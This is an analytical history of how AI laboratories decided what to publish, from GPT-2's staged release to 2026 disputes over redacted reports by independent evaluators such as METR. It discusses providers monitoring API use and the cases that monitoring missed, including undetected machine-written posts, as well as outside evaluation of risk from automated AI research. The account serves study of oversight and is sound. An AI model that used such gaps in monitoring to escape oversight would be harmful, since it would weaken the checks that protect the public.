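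Many authors found the new task difficult. The Partnership on AI, citing an early study by Abuhamad and Rheault, reported that some researchers felt responsible for the effects of their work but were ill-equipped or confused about what to do. Others thought such effects were not their concern. The Partnership also expected statements to become generic if, for example, everyone working on facial recognition repeated the same warning about surveillance. It wanted authors to focus on what their own paper made newly possible, and it joined other researchers in asking conferences for guidance and good examples.

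In 2021 NeurIPS turned to a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. It kept the checklist in later years, and authors may answer "no" to an item if they explain why. ICML began requiring an impact statement in 2024, but it offers a stock sentence for authors who see nothing in particular to highlight. These rules make researchers spend a few minutes considering the consequences of their work, but seldom lead anyone to withhold it.

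Conferences are badly placed to do more, because by the time reviewers reach a decision, the paper is often already online, sometimes with the code and weights. Rejecting it then deprives the researchers of prestige but doesn't keep their work private. The threat of rejection has some influence on university researchers, but a company that wants attention for a new model can publish on its own site.

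### Why nobody could tell a laboratory to wait

The Partnership on AI suggested that the field explore an outside body modelled on the US biosecurity board that reviewed the H5N1 research. It acknowledged that a national board could not cover an international field and that, because the biosecurity board had reversed its position, no one knew whether the scientists would have kept complying. A body built on this model would also have had only advisory powers.

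Such a body would also have needed a definition of dangerous research. Biologists sort microbes into risk levels, each with its own precautions, but the Partnership could offer only an incomplete list of warning signs. One was research that makes it possible to impersonate people or human abilities, which, taken literally, would have subjected a large share of work on language, speech and video to extra scrutiny.

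Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers how far they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and a hypothetical international research organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory, scored above 2, and the Partnership scored 1.89. None of these could give companies orders. Governments could, but researchers trusted them much less, and those working in the United States gave the US military only 0.73.

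The remaining possibility was for the laboratories to give up some of their own freedom. Google already reviewed its research for possible abuse before sharing it, and other companies had internal reviews, though they rarely published the details. But a company can overrule its own review when a competitor is about to publish. Submitting to an outside panel would remove that option, and a company that did so in 2019 would have put itself at a disadvantage, since nothing obliged its rivals to join. The Partnership could convene the companies, but it had no power over what they did afterward.

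Governments might have supplied that power if something had frightened them. The United States set up its biosecurity board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. GPT-2 had caused no comparable shock, and the Partnership hoped that AI researchers would act without waiting for one.

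## Paid access takes the place of release, 2020–2023

While the Partnership on AI was consulting researchers about shared rules, OpenAI adopted a practice that needed no one else's agreement. In May 2020 it published a paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and in June it began selling access to the model through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program could send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back, but the customer never received the model's weights.

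GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2, but it had more than 100 times as many parameters (175 billion) and took more than 100 times as much computing to train. Users could give it a task by typing a description and an example or two, such as an English phrase with its French translation, followed by a new word to translate. According to Shevlane, readers generally could not tell its fake news articles from real ones.

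### A dull paper and a popular product

OpenAI's researchers tried to keep the GPT-3 paper from attracting attention. Cameron, the senior employee who had described the GPT-2 decision to Shevlane, said they delayed it for some months because they worried about AGI. The wait was tense because another laboratory might have published first. They then wrote what Cameron called a "really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, and gave little prominence to samples of GPT-3's writing. OpenAI did not introduce the paper on its blog.

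The API undid much of this. It began in early 2020 as a tool for OpenAI staff to experiment with GPT-3, until some of them thought it might be good enough to sell. But a product needs publicity, and in July early customers posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software. Shevlane found that web searches for the model peaked that month, nearly two months after the paper appeared.

Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, thought OpenAI should have kept quiet about the result itself. He told Shevlane that most researchers had considered it silly to simply make models bigger, that this view had usefully slowed progress, and that "OpenAI just torched all of that".

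### Why OpenAI sold access

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing it. Sales would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run the model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily.

All three reasons favoured the same decision, so the decision alone doesn't show which mattered most. Cameron's account of how the API began suggests that research convenience and then money came first. But OpenAI also accepted restrictions that cost it sales. It reviewed every product before launch and refused to approve open-ended text generators, while it had tens of thousands of applications for access. A company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

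Microsoft (2020), which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced in September 2020 that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. In its own post that day, OpenAI (2020) mentioned a licence for Microsoft's products and services but not exclusivity, and said that API customers would keep their access. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". Microsoft could therefore build on the technology directly, while everyone else had to use the API. The deal probably did little to increase misuse, since Microsoft had its own reasons to guard the code. But OpenAI's need for money, rather than concern about misuse, explains why it made the deal.

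### Lending a tool without giving it away

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that the debate about publication norms had focused too much on which information to share. Model weights are information, but they are also a tool, and a developer can let people use a tool without revealing its design.

He thought that selective disclosure could not separate good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers had found that their chatbot DialoGPT often wrote offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. The release was useless except to people who found substitute code online, and they got the whole chatbot. GPT-2's staged release had a similar weakness, because the smaller versions were worse at almost everything, including harmless uses.

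A developer that keeps the model on its own computers has finer controls.

| What the provider can do | How OpenAI did it with GPT-3 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Automatic tools scanned text going into and out of the model, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day by March 2021 | The same text can be honest or deceptive depending on where someone posts it |
| Limit use | Developers needed approval before launching a product, and every customer had a quota | It is hard to write rules that allow a demonstration to friends but forbid a provocative public one |
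| Withdraw access | OpenAI could cut off a customer or prohibit a type of product | A ban hurts paying customers, so the provider has a reason to hesitate |

The quotas also made it harder to copy GPT-3 by training a new model on its answers.

OpenAI's monitoring caught one early case of misuse and missed another. In April 2021 OpenAI noticed that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. It had the game's makers add a filter, but players complained that it also blocked phrases like "8-year-old laptop". OpenAI did not catch Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate who borrowed a doctoral student's access in the summer of 2020 and posted a machine-written self-help article roughly every day for two weeks. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. The articles contained nothing forbidden, and the deception was in presenting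 them as human work.

After two years of running the service, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. That supports Shevlane's case for keeping control, because a provider can change its rules when it learns something new. OpenAI (2024) gave a stronger example in a comment to a US government agency. Working with Microsoft, it had found state-backed hackers using its newer models and disrupted their operations, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. The hackers may have moved to another model afterwards, so the episode shows that a provider can remove an abuser, but not that doing so prevented an attack.

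### Who holds the power

Shevlane responded to the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models. He argued that publishing weights does not give the public that power, because each user gains the freedom to use the model as they like but no say in how anyone else uses it. A widely available tool also doesn't always benefit the weak most. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee can't use AI surveillance software to monitor their boss.

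Shevlane wanted governments or independent bodies to set rules for providers. He also suggested a shared service that would host models for universities and small companies and decide who could use them and for what. His reply to the objection depends heavily on such arrangements, but when he wrote, OpenAI made its own rules for GPT-3 and could change them as it liked.

This arrangement both helped and limited outside researchers. Cameron said that more than 15 universities were using GPT-3 through OpenAI's academic programme, compared with four research partners for GPT-2. Researchers tested the model's mathematics and truthfulness and found that it was biased against Muslims. Users got it to write better code than OpenAI's staff had. But researchers could not examine the model's internal workings, remove parts of it or retrain it freely. The organisers of BigScience, a research collaboration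 that later built its own model, complained that they also lacked the training data and the partly trained versions, which they needed to answer many scientific questions.

Shevlane thought providers could meet some of these needs. For instance, a researcher might send in a program for analysing the model, and the provider could run it and return the results. This would let outsiders study the model's internals without receiving a copy, but only if the provider agreed to run their tests.

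### EleutherAI tries to rebuild GPT-3

Leahy did not want to depend on such permission. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI as an online chat group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 openly. He had come to believe that many more researchers needed to study models of this kind before anyone built a dangerous one.

EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* argues that important safety research requires access to a model's weights, and that models of GPT-3's size were safe enough to share because GPT-3 had been in use without causing a catastrophe. The group said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters. It also estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when its paper came out, because the paper showed well-funded groups how simple the method was.

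The 99% figure is a guess, and it is more plausible for a race than for misuse, since a small-time fraudster could do nothing with the paper alone. EleutherAI answered that the most dangerous 1% of actors do almost all the harm and would get the technology anyway. It added that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, just about anyone could.

The volunteers' experience counts against that last point. Google's free computing programme had supplied enough computing power for Leahy's GPT-2 but could not supply enough for GPT-3. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, offered its GPUs in return for help testing them, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed the machines. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. GPT-3 was about two years old by then and still nearly nine times larger than EleutherAI's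 20-billion-parameter model.

### Two open rivals of full size

Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its OPT model in May 2022. The largest version, OPT-175B, matched GPT-3 in size and came within about 2% of its average accuracy on 14 tests. According to the model card in *OPT* (2022), the licence allowed only non-commercial use. Researchers had to apply for OPT-175B's weights, but anyone could download the training code.

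BigScience published BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, that July. French research agencies had given the project €3 million of computing. Hugging Face, the project's main organiser, had waited for OpenAI in 2019 before releasing a larger model. This time it let anyone download the weights under a licence with restrictions. Users could not give medical advice with BLOOM, predict for the police who would commit a crime, or publish its text without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passed on the model, or a modified version of it, had to impose the same restrictions.

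BigScience's rules resembled OpenAI's, but BigScience couldn't see how people used their copies of BLOOM, so its licence could deter companies that feared a lawsuit but not anonymous scammers. Running a private copy was also cheap for people with the technical skill to do it. Ben Cottier estimated that generating 150 million words cost about $240 in computing with BLOOM and $4,000 through OpenAI's API.

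### What slowed the copies

Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, examines nine models using public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts. A near equivalent of GPT-2 was online after 27 weeks. Cottier counts 23 months from GPT-3 to OPT-175B, its first successful replication.

| Cottier's best estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
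| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including failed attempts and experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The figures are rough, and GPT-3's total could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Meta paid less partly because it had newer chips. It also built on Megatron-LM, training code that Nvidia published in 2019 and kept improving. BLOOM and EleutherAI's largest model relied on the same code.

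Cottier concluded that computing cost was the main obstacle to replication, followed by expertise, and that publication decisions mattered less. He estimated that knowing all of OpenAI's training settings saved a later developer about 8% of its computing bill. If OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI might have finished two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner.

Large companies could already afford the computing. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but did not reveal it for another year. Cottier, in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models by six months, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months. The two companies had lacked the insight that making models bigger would work so well. He could not tell whether they got it from the paper,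 the publicity or private contacts.

If Cottier is right, OpenAI's policy kept GPT-3 from people with little money for about two years, while its richest competitors learned from OpenAI what to build. The policy was useful against misuse but may have made the race closer. Cottier's evidence covers only one kind of model over about two years, and he had low to medium confidence in what it implies for policy.

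His study also identified nine comparable models from before OPT-175B, and none of their developers had made the weights widely accessible. In 2019 two students had been able to end the delay, but few groups could afford a model like GPT-3, and those that could had discovered that they could charge for access. AI21 and Cohere, a Canadian company, sold access to their models under rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that in AI21's terms of use, the company's own name often linked to OpenAI's Charter by mistake. Commercial interest sustained this pattern at least as much as any shared belief about danger did.

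### The LLaMA leak

Cottier left leaks out of his study, which he finished in December 2022, because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

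Meta had used the same approach with OPT-175B, but a stolen copy of LLaMA was far easier to use. Its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single GPU. Leahy had told Shevlane that the hardware for running a model of GPT-3's size cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Within weeks of the leak, a programmer had run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had trained the same model to follow instructions for less than $600.

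Shevlane had warned the year before that a developer who gives information to selected people cannot stop them from passing it on. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people might qualify for OPT-175B's weights. Even if careful vetting reduced each recipient's independent chance of leaking them to one in a thousand, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. OpenAI's handful of GPT-2 partners had posed a much smaller risk of a leak, but they could also do much less research.

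Meta used copyright complaints to remove some copies but could not recall the rest. In June two US senators asked the company in a letter why it had not foreseen the leak. In July Meta made the next version, Llama 2, free to download and allowed most businesses to use it. The company had kept selective access for one model generation, and the leak had already shown that many people wanted the weights.

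### Anthropic waits, and ChatGPT arrives

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, at first kept its model off the market rather than selling restricted access. In a March 2023 essay on AI safety, it said that it had trained the first version of its chat model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It was wary even of public demonstrations. It said it was now releasing Claude because the best public models had nearly caught up.

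They had done so largely through ChatGPT, a free chat service that OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. It ran on an improved descendant of GPT-3 and, by one widely quoted estimate, had 100 million users within two months. Google had given the public little access to its own chat model, LaMDA, but on 6 February 2023 it announced a competing service called Bard. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology.

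Anthropic may therefore have postponed this rush by about half a year. An early Claude might not have caused the same excitement, though, since ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. The only direct evidence of Anthropic's motive is its own account, which appeared days before it began selling Claude. Still, it gave up the chance to be first, which is a sacrifice for a new company. It had been less cautious about revealing its methods. In April 2022, its researchers had published a detailed paper on training a helpful chat assistant.

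Anthropic disclosed its restraint only after ending it, so the decision could not encourage anyone else to wait. It may even have had the opposite effect. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to launch ChatGPT amid rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. They believed a rival had something, but had no promise that it would stay private. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI announced GPT-4 in a report that left out even the model's size.

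## Safety reasons and trade secrecy become hard to tell apart, 2023–2026

In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2's method but held back the model. With GPT-4, announced on 14 March 2023, it sold access to the model but kept the method secret. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, the computing used, the hardware, the dataset or the training method. It justifies this in half a sentence, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

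OpenAI did publish a lot about GPT-4's performance. The model scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI also described the risks it foresaw and said it had forecast some of GPT-4's results from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. It graphed one of these forecasts but rescaled the computing axis so that GPT-4's value was 1. Readers could see that the forecast had worked without learning how much computing power was used to train GPT-4.

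OpenAI presented forecasting as a contribution to safety, since a developer that knows roughly what its next model will do can prepare for it. But it would also be useful to a rival to know that spending more on computing brings predictable gains.

OpenAI didn't explain what danger publishing the missing details would pose. The details would mostly have helped other large companies, not fraudsters, so the safety reason makes sense only as a version of Bostrom's argument about a closer race, or as preparation for more dangerous models. In the first case, the safety and competitive reasons both amount to stopping rivals from catching up.

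### Sutskever ranks the reasons

Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, was franker in an interview the next day. Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* reports him saying that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change once people could easily use such models to cause great harm. Asked why OpenAI no longer shared its research as it once had, he answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." That overstates how much his own views had changed, since he had told Musk privately in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open.

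He gave the same account at Stanford on 26 April 2023, in a conversation with the lecturer Ravi Belani (Stanford eCorner, *Inside OpenAI*, 2023). Belani asked him whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or for financial reasons, such as the need for Microsoft's money. He answered that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the driving reason, and that the field was in "the competitive phase" (STVP, *Open source vs closed source AI*, 2024).

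This is good evidence about OpenAI's motives, because a company that wanted to look responsible would have named safety first. It also means that OpenAI became less open earlier than Sutskever had planned, and because of competition rather than safety.

The critics focused more on what outsiders would lose than on OpenAI's reasons for secrecy. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to keep its secrets but thought it had set a bad precedent. He asked how researchers elsewhere could suggest a fix when the model went wrong.

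Others suspected that OpenAI feared lawsuits, since artists and a photo agency were already suing the makers of image generators over their training data. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

Sutskever granted that outside study of the models would be useful, and OpenAI had given some academic institutions access. This partly answers Falcon's objection, since researchers can find many faults by using a model. It helps Schmidt less, because he wanted to know where to look for faults. A general description of the data sources would have helped him and revealed fairly little to rivals, though the exact mixture of data may be among the most valuable things a laboratory knows.

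Jess Whittlestone, who had co-written two of the 2019 papers on publication and now led AI policy at a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but that a company should not be the only judge of them. She wanted agreed practices, with independent third parties examining the risks.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google had particular reason to regret its openness, because in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI built every GPT model. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind now vetted papers more strictly. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

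By 2025, DeepMind was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

A six-month embargo on methods is consistent with Bostrom's case for protecting a lead, whatever Google's reasons were. Withholding other papers is harder to defend on those grounds. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats the scientists' claim that DeepMind also held back work showing its own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Neither kind of result would help a rival build a better model quickly, and users would want to know both. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times*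 that the company did publish research on security flaws, after giving the affected firm time to fix them. The accusation comes from unnamed staff, so it is hard to say how often papers were stopped for these reasons.

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by delaying the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost everyone who had argued for publication restraint since 2016, including Bostrom and OpenAI, had exempted safety information.

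### Stanford's transparency scores

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. Their index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, including ones on training data, computing, the model's basic properties and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
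| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 |

The averages come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though Stanford University's announcement (2025) gives the last average as 40. The fall of 17 points exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers made the test harder. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added indicators on subjects such as how companies acquire data and raised the standard for several existing ones. It also scored a different set of companies. Two of the newcomers, xAI and the image company Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points each.

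Participation is a clearer measure because a company can take part without revealing trade secrets, by leaving questions blank and accepting a lower score. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to write a report on their own practices, compared with only 30% in 2025.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and design. In 2023 OpenAI felt it had to give a reason for leaving these out, but two years later the omission was ordinary. OpenAI's rivals did in a sense match its restraint, but there is no sign that they were responding to a danger. Stanford University attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to value transparency.

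Companies that sell mostly to other businesses did much better. The four in this group averaged about five times as many points as the rest on questions about what went into a model. IBM scored 95 overall, the highest mark in any edition. Business customers may insist on knowing where a model's data came from, in which case a company could profit from being transparent. IBM's result also shows that detailed disclosure is feasible, though its models were well behind the best, so it had fewer secrets that a competitor would want.

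As a group, the five companies with open-weight models outscored the eight without, but three of them, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, finished in the bottom half. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26.

### Who edits the evaluators

If a company can't safely publish something, an outsider it trusts could read it and report the conclusions. By 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI supported this idea. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

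Two people told Reuters that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 13 October 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the laboratories, said that what a company regards as its crucial property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. This overlap led to arguments and redactions.

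The two companies disputed parts of this, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

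Reuters' sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. So the companies may simply have been slow to turn a public promise into a contract. Their fear of leaks was also reasonable, since an evaluator who has worked inside two laboratories could unintentionally pass on a method.

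On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, access like an employee's. It said it could not publish safety information that might help malicious actors, or safety information that was commercially sensitive, such as facts about computing and training. This was more candid than OpenAI's half-sentence of 2023 because it separated the two reasons, but readers still could not tell which reason applied to a particular gap in a report.

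*Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms for METR's publications. Anthropic could not veto them, but it could require cuts in narrow, predefined categories, including customer data and model design. METR could say publicly whether it thought a cut was justified, but could not reveal what Anthropic had removed.

### Why companies give models away

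Commercial motives explain a good deal of openness as well. Meta's are the best documented, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained them in a July 2024 essay. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, as Meta had when it had to follow Apple's rules for phone apps. He also expected outside programmers to improve Llama and make it a standard, and argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

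Llama's licence fitted the commercial reasons better than the safety one. From Llama 2 onward, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release needed Meta's permission to use the model. This restricted Meta's largest rivals but hardly anyone who might use Llama for crime.

A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In a call with investors the same day, he wondered whether sharing very large models mainly helped competitors. By December Bloomberg was reporting that Meta was working on a model it might sell rather than give away, and in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Much like OpenAI in 2023, Meta had cited both safety and competition as reasons for becoming more closed, and competition would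 have been a sufficient reason on its own. Meta had also spent heavily on researchers and data centres by then, so it had more to gain from charging for its models.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory owned by a hedge fund, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. It let anyone use R1 commercially and train other models on R1's answers. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer the previous summer that secrecy gave a company only a temporary advantage in a fast-changing field. He thought a company's lasting advantage was its staff, and that publishing earned them respect and helped attract more. OpenAI's founders had reasoned the same way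 when they were newcomers.

OpenAI soon returned to open weights. Days after R1's success, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source, though not all his colleagues agreed. In August 2025 the company published two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a licence that allowed almost any use. Altman told CNBC that competition from Chinese open models had been a factor in the release, because much of the world would otherwise build on them.

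Safety influenced how OpenAI released gpt-oss. It postponed the release twice that summer, the second time explicitly for more safety tests. It also trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published the models after concluding that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk. Clark later wished OpenAI had run this kind of experiment on GPT-2. But OpenAI published the models largely for competitive reasons. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, had predicted in 2023 that within a few years everyone would see open-sourcing AI as unwise.

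### What a rival can infer from silence

Restraint can spread from one developer to another only if the second believes the first has found something worth being careful about. The more often developers withhold results for other reasons, the less the second should believe this.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has built something dangerous, and that a laboratory that had done so would withhold its work 90% of the time. If nearly everyone publishes by custom, a laboratory with nothing dangerous might withhold its work only 10% of the time. Seeing the laboratory withhold its work would then raise the rival's estimate from 20% to about 69%. If trade secrecy is normal and laboratories withhold harmless work 80% of the time, the estimate would rise only to about 22%.

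If matching the restraint is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above a third, the rival should hold back in the first situation and carry on in the second, even though the first laboratory behaved the same way in both. The first situation is roughly that of 2019, when withholding a language model was unusual enough to make other groups ask why, though many researchers suspected a publicity stunt even then. By 2025, six leading companies disclosed no basic information about their models, so a rival could learn almost nothing from one more omission.

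When a company keeps a method secret because it is valuable, its competitors have a reason to look for the method and may even hurry. They have a reason to pause if they believe the company has found a danger. A competitor that can't tell why the company is silent may prefer to assume the reason is commercial, because that assumption also suits its own plans.

A decision to release a model's weights is no easier to interpret than a decision to withhold them. When Meta published Llama's weights, a rival could not conclude that Meta had found them safe, because Meta had business reasons to publish them regardless. The tests on gpt-oss were more informative because OpenAI described what it had looked for and what result would have counted as high risk.

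### When a mixed motive is good enough

A mixed motive doesn't make a policy bad. If keeping weights private reduces fraud, it does so whether or not the company also profits. OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons from the start for selling access to GPT-3, and the service still let it cut off abusers.

Restraint may also last longer when it is profitable. In 2019, other developers waited for OpenAI out of courtesy for only a few months, whereas companies that charged for access kept their weights private for years. Managers who give up revenue for safety have to defend the decision again every quarter, which they don't have to do when caution is profitable.

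That is a strong argument for keeping weights private but a weaker one for secrecy in general. Companies that keep secrets for profit have reason to hide anything that would hurt their business, which can include poor test results and doubtful training data. They also have reason to keep a secret only while it is profitable. OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to publish weights until competition from Chinese companies gave it a commercial reason to publish some. Meta moved in the opposite direction within a year. People could rely on either company's earlier policy for safety only while market conditions supported it.

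The reply also covers only what one company's policy achieves. A rival deciding whether to make its own sacrifice still needs to know whether there is a danger, and it can't learn that from a policy that would have been profitable even if there were no danger.

### Four tests

Outsiders can check whether a company's behaviour fits a safety reason better than a commercial one, even though they can't observe its motives. They can look at whether the company also withholds harmless details, whether it gives vetted safety researchers access, whether it has stated a condition for releasing what it has withheld, and whether it loses anything by holding back.

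The GPT-4 report is one case. The other is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

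| Test | GPT-4 report, 2023 | Cuts to METR's study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless details withheld too? | Yes, if the danger is misuse; unclear if it is a race | Unclear, though METR listed important evidence it could not discuss |
| Access for vetted safety researchers? | To the model for some; a promise of technical details for others | Yes, for METR |
| Stated condition for release? | No | No |
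| Cost to the company? | Very little | Very little |

The first test works well when a company says it withheld information to prevent misuse. GPT-4's parameter count would not help anyone write a phishing email, so OpenAI could not have withheld it for that reason. The test works badly when the stated concern is racing, since any fact that helps a competitor then counts as harmful. Anthropic's cuts are the extreme example. Information that would speed up other developers' research is both a trade secret and a race hazard because it helps competitors, so a selfish company and a conscientious one might delete the same paragraphs.

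In October, Anthropic had described narrow categories in which it could demand cuts, but METR wrote that for this study Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The two descriptions may refer to separate agreements. Such a broad right makes it easier to cut harmless material along with sensitive material, and readers depend on METR to notice when that happens.

Anthropic does best on access. METR saw a private version of the company's risk report and much other internal data, and it was free to disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company using redaction to protect its image would have wanted to remove that second judgment. OpenAI had only announced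 a plan, in 2023, to share further technical details with outsiders who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

A company that gives one evaluator access may still refuse others with a good claim to it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for the full text of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused, writing in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the cuts made METR's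 work hard to verify.

Byrne replied the same day, 4 December, under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He wrote that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This request makes it easier to distinguish safety reasons from trade secrecy than his first one did. If the committee keeps the text confidential, sharing it won't speed up anyone's research, so the only remaining safety objection is the risk of a leak.

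Both companies fail the third test. OpenAI named no date or event after which it would reveal GPT-4's details, and White described the cuts only as a trade-off that Anthropic would "continue to assess". Either could have promised to publish after two years, or once competitors had openly described the same methods. Such a promise is easy to make if the concern is a short-lived lead, but awkward for a company that hopes to keep a secret for as long as it is worth money. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo came closer to meeting this test, although nobody had presented it as a safety measure.

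The most useful way for a rival to test whether a lab's secrecy is really about safety is to look at what the lab gave up, because a sacrifice is hard to fake. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers by withholding GPT-4's details, but it also kept them from competitors. It made a real sacrifice by spending months testing the model after training finished in August 2022, but it could have done that and still published the details. Anthropic likewise gave up nothing commercially by cutting METR's evidence, though it took a risk by letting METR see the evidence at all.

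Holding back a finished product is far more expensive. A company that delays a model its customers would pay for loses sales every week, and its rivals can see this. *USA: Anthropic* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), an exchange of written questions and answers in the British Parliament, includes a question about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister's answer of 3 December did not discuss the pause.

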